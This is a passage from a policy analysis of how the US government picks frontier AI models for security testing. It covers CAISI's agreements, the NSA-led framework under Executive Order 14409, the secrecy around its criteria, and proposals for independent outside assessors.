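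There are exceptions. Companies developed a larger share of the 72 prominent models than of all the models surveyed, and EvolutionaryScale kept its largest model closed to sell access. In an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, Teran describes companies building an advantage on private biological data. This could concentrate the strongest abilities in a few well-funded firms, where outsiders would find them harder to see. If drug companies came to prefer models that a government had tested, such firms would have reason to complain about being left out. So far there is no public sign that any customer asks for government testing.

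The argument that testing costs protect a few companies could matter more in future. The compute thresholds in existing laws exclude small specialised biology models. A law that covered them would put the cost of testing on university groups with no revenue, unless the government paid.

Google DeepMind would make a good test case, because it has an agreement with CAISI and makes specialised science models as well as chatbots. If CAISI tests neither DeepMind's biology models nor equally capable ones from universities, officials are choosing by type of model rather than by company. CAISI hasn't said whether the agreement covers anything besides Gemini.

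## Who decides which models are tested, and whether others can get in

CAISI does not appear to have published the text of its agreements or a rule for choosing which models to test. In June 2026, President Trump created a second American testing scheme by executive order. The White House has kept the scheme largely private, but the order is public and is the best starting point for working out who chooses the models.

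### What the executive order covers

The president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. He gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to decide how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days they had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

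- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- help officials choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so a company that gave its partners a two-week head start might have to hand over the model 44 days before the public could use it.

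Agencies can't use this part of the order to set up mandatory licensing, but Congress could still create a licensing system, and a president could sign a different order.

The order doesn't mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A model that could help someone grow a virus, but was poor at hacking, would fall below the threshold. A specialised biology model would almost certainly never qualify, however dangerous it was. Most leading chatbots are good at both science and hacking, so the threshold probably catches many of the models that a weapons tester would choose anyway. Once officials have a covered model, the order doesn't stop them from asking it about pathogens, though the developer can negotiate limits on how they use it.

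The framework that officials wrote under the order may be broader. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Biology could count as such a risk, but the framework reportedly doesn't define either term clearly.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects the government's secret networks, decides whether a model is covered. The NSA also helps build the tests and set the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The agencies must consult NIST when they design the scheme, but the NSA director can rule on a model without consulting it. The order doesn't mention CAISI.

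Breaking Defense (2026) reports that sharing a model early is voluntary, but that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessment. If a company refuses early access, the agency can presumably still test the model once it is on sale.

The table compares the two schemes as far as the public record allows.

| | CAISI's agreements | Framework under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | National security risks, including biological and chemical weapons | Hacking in the order; "national security risks" in the framework, reportedly |
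| Who chooses the models | CAISI, with growing White House involvement | The NSA director |
| Criteria | None published | Classified tests and threshold |
| Open-weight models before release | Unknown | Reportedly excluded |
| Published way to apply | None found | A right to ask, but no published procedure |

### A threshold that outsiders can't check

If testing follows danger, one would expect a rule that specifies abilities and applies to any developer. The order comes close, because its threshold doesn't depend on a company's size, nationality or history with the government.

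The framework departs from it by exempting open models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. Chinese developers probably wouldn't have volunteered anyway. But OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta have all released open-weight models, and a government concerned only with danger would have invited them to submit their next ones before release, when they could still act on a bad result.

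It is less clear that the exemption protects companies with closed models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that some people think it helps developers trying to catch up, because they face fewer regulatory obstacles, while others fear that customers will turn to closed models that look "government-approved". The framework also reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, which would be an odd statement to include if officials wanted to shield closed models from open competitors.

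Open developers had some influence too. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia staff took part in the August meetings and that Jensen Huang, who favours open models, had met the president and the Commerce secretary the week before. Nobody has shown that Huang shaped the exemption.

The secret threshold is a bigger problem for anyone trying to judge the scheme. Suppose the NSA's tests give scores out of 100, the large companies' models score between 62 and 85, and a start-up's model scores 58. Officials may have set the threshold at 60 after judging when a model becomes dangerous. Or they may have started with a list of companies and set the threshold just below their lowest score. An outsider can't tell which happened without seeing the scores and the reasoning.

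Officials have good reasons to keep some details of the testing secret. Developers could train their models on published test questions, and a developer that knew the threshold might make its model score just below it. Neither reason applies to the names of the participating companies, the rules on who can take part or a deadline for replying to a developer. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank generally sceptical of regulation, complains that the administration has not disclosed the companies or the criteria.

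The White House briefed selected companies on the framework on 4 August but had not published it by 10 September, when CBS News reported on the delay. By then Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had sued for the text and for records of the legal authority behind it. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, covered the suit under a headline about allegations of hidden corruption, but no evidence of corruption has become public.

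In September the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy over the documents, but it then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page, including the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. They cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged government documents, such as drafts and legal advice.

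The public record doesn't show how much the companies helped to write those seven pages, and without the drafts, outsiders can't tell whether a company changed anything important. The order required officials to design the framework with developers, so some consultation would have been normal. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details on the day of the briefing, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. That counts slightly against the charge of regulatory capture, which requires evidence that the industry did something to shape the policy.

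### White House control over CAISI

In about April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage CAISI, according to the report in The Information that Reuters relayed. White House involvement in CAISI therefore began around the time of the alarm over Mythos Preview, before the order and the three May agreements. The three CAISI officials the administration planned to move to the White House in October would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

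On 9 June Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that the White House was reining in CAISI. Officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI still published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and its joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3 six days later, both before the framework was complete. It published its report on GLM-5.3 in September, after members of Congress had begun asking why the centre had stopped publishing.

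So either the pause was short or it had exceptions. All three later reports were about Chinese models, which suggests an exception for them. But CAISI's other public assessments since September 2025 were also of Chinese models, so a pause that covered only American ones would have made little visible difference. Continuing the reports on Chinese models had political support. *CAISI Letter* (Senator Budd's office, 2026), which cites the Journal's story, praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones.

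In November ABC News reported that the centre's staff were informally answering to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House didn't respond to ABC's specific questions about the centre. Nobody has produced an example of a test finding that the White House changed or suppressed, and the story reports a fear that this could happen. The risk is still real, because whoever decides which results to publish can make one company look safer than another without changing any tests.

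CAISI has little legal protection against such pressure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no law sets out its responsibilities, including its agreements with companies and its tests of foreign models. An administration could reassign the work or drop it without asking Congress. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. Critics could see this as an established company supporting a body that benefits it, although the centre would also need more money to test other companies' models.

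### Whether a smaller developer can get in

The order lets any developer ask whether its model is covered, which formally gives other companies a way in. But it sets no deadline for an answer, as the law-firm site WSGR Data Advisor points out, and gives developers little chance to challenge the answer they get. Under its closing provisions, companies can't sue to enforce it. The administration doesn't appear to have said publicly where to send requests. Semafor noted that companies that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to take part without having read the terms.

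A developer that asked would also be asking about hacking tests. For weapons testing, it would have to approach CAISI. The Commerce Department described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing when it renamed the centre in 2025, so a start-up knows whom to contact. But CAISI doesn't seem to have published an application procedure, eligibility rules or a waiting list.

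There is no public case of a smaller developer asking for a weapons test and getting a refusal or a long delay. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers are worried about the framework, and that even companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model, but names no developer that applied and failed. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have seen the rules, and adds that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Missing the preview is a disadvantage, but it doesn't mean a developer was refused testing.

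The lack of public complaints is only weak evidence that CAISI has refused no developers. If each refused developer had a one-in-five chance of complaining publicly, the chance of hearing no complaints would be 11% after ten refusals and 64% after two. A policy of turning away many small developers would therefore probably have come to light, while a few refusals might not. Perhaps nobody has applied, since a start-up that doesn't know whether it is eligible, or what a test would involve, has little reason to apply.

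The reported terms would also deter some start-ups. Companies would have to keep a model in a high-security environment during the review, log everyone who used it and limit their own employees' access. These fixed costs and delays would be hardest on a start-up, which might have to stop developing its only model for a month.

Sources also told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out. That is consistent with a shortage of testers, which is getting worse at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one of the agencies that help run the new tests. The administration has cut CISA's staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. If officials exclude weak models regardless of who makes them, small developers have no special reason to complain, but outsiders would need to see the threshold to know whether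 that is the case.

### Politics as a third explanation

Neither danger nor protection explains very well why Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI when they did. Google DeepMind was one of the three companies that concluded in mid-2025 that a new model might be close to helping novices with weapons. If that danger had driven the agreements, Google DeepMind should have been among the first to sign, but it signed about nine months later. Danger alone doesn't easily explain Microsoft's agreement either, since Microsoft is better known for selling OpenAI's models than for its own.

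The politics of AI testing changed shortly before the three agreements were signed. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the Office of the National Cyber Director met with technology companies and trade groups. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering a plan to require the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. CAISI announced the agreements the next day, and Axios called the news a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach.

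The companies can't have negotiated the agreements overnight, and none of the three is known to have given the Pentagon plan as its reason for signing. But all three sell AI to government agencies, and voluntary tests by a small measurement office probably looked better to them than compulsory ones by the Pentagon. Officials also wanted to be seen acting on hacking. Warnings about biological weapons in 2025 led to no new public agreements for most of a year, while a warning about hacking led to three agreements in about a month and an executive order in two months.

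This differs from regulatory capture as Stigler described it, in which an industry steers its regulator. Here the government seems to have steered the companies, as it also did when it pressed Meta to sign and restricted foreign access to Fable 5. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who knew the discussions as saying that the August framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Companies that cooperate for that reason may still gain an advantage over those that can't, but they didn't need to design the system to get it.

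If political favour decided who gets tested, Anthropic should have been the first to lose its place. It has quarrelled with the administration for much of 2026, yet it kept its testing agreement and attended the August briefing. The political explanation would predict very little if it also held that officials test companies they distrust. Anthropic's agreement, like OpenAI's, dates from the Biden administration and survived the change of president. Both companies were making leading models in 2024 and still are, so capability explains their place better than politics does.

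Rivalry with China better explains what CAISI publishes. Its reports on Chinese models follow the AI Action Plan, even in measuring political bias, and leave out virology scores. But rivalry can't be the only motive, because officials who wanted only to discredit Chinese models could have published alarming biology scores, if they had any.

The rivalry with China has had less effect on testing before release. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that the August framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." Chinese developers have little to gain from the American government's approval, so a voluntary scheme leaves out the companies that worry Washington most. Politics may also explain why CAISI isn't known to have tested Mistral's models, since Mistral is neither an American company that Washington can easily pressure nor a Chinese rival it wants to measure.

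Politics therefore seems to explain the timing of the newer agreements, the priority given to hacking and the focus of the public reports, but it does not explain why Anthropic and OpenAI came first. A clearer test would come from an American open-weight model as capable as the best Chinese one. If CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese model within weeks but nothing about the American one, danger could not explain the difference.

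### Outside assessors and published criteria

In October the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that advises on science policy, proposed two fixes to the executive order's scheme. Its main worry is that the NSA director both helps to set the standard and applies it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

It proposes that the Pentagon choose outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which universities and non-profits usually run under long-term contracts. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE. These centres have security clearances and already work with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict other work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers, unlike the auditors that companies will hire under the September accord. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they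 do when outside assessors check cloud services before agencies use them.

The federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would describe what a partner does and can do, so that a hospital network or software company could tell whether it qualified for early access to a powerful model.

It acknowledges that adding an assessor takes time and resources, but argues that this is manageable because the centres already have staff, contracts and secure buildings. Time may be the harder problem. If an assessor used ten days of a 30-day review, the government's own testers would have 20 left, unless the two worked at the same time. Assessors would also compete with CAISI and the AI companies for the same few specialists.

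A centre can also be independent of developers and still depend on the government. One that gets most of its money from the Pentagon may be reluctant to tell the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, that the NSA's threshold makes no sense. The centres would do more to ease the suspicion that companies influence the tests than the fear that the White House does. Congress could address that fear more directly by legally requiring a civilian agency to test models. Nolan reports that a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership.

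Neither of the federation's proposals would by itself get a small developer a weapons test. The assessors would check hacking ability, and the published criteria would cover who gets early access to models, not whose models the government examines. Both ideas could be extended. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the nuclear weapons laboratories, are also federally funded research centres, and their staff could check CAISI's nuclear tests and some of its biological ones. CAISI could publish a page or two of criteria for developers, with an address for requests and a deadline for answering them. Writing this would take very little work, but CAISI would then have to answer whoever applied, on a budget of $10 million a year.
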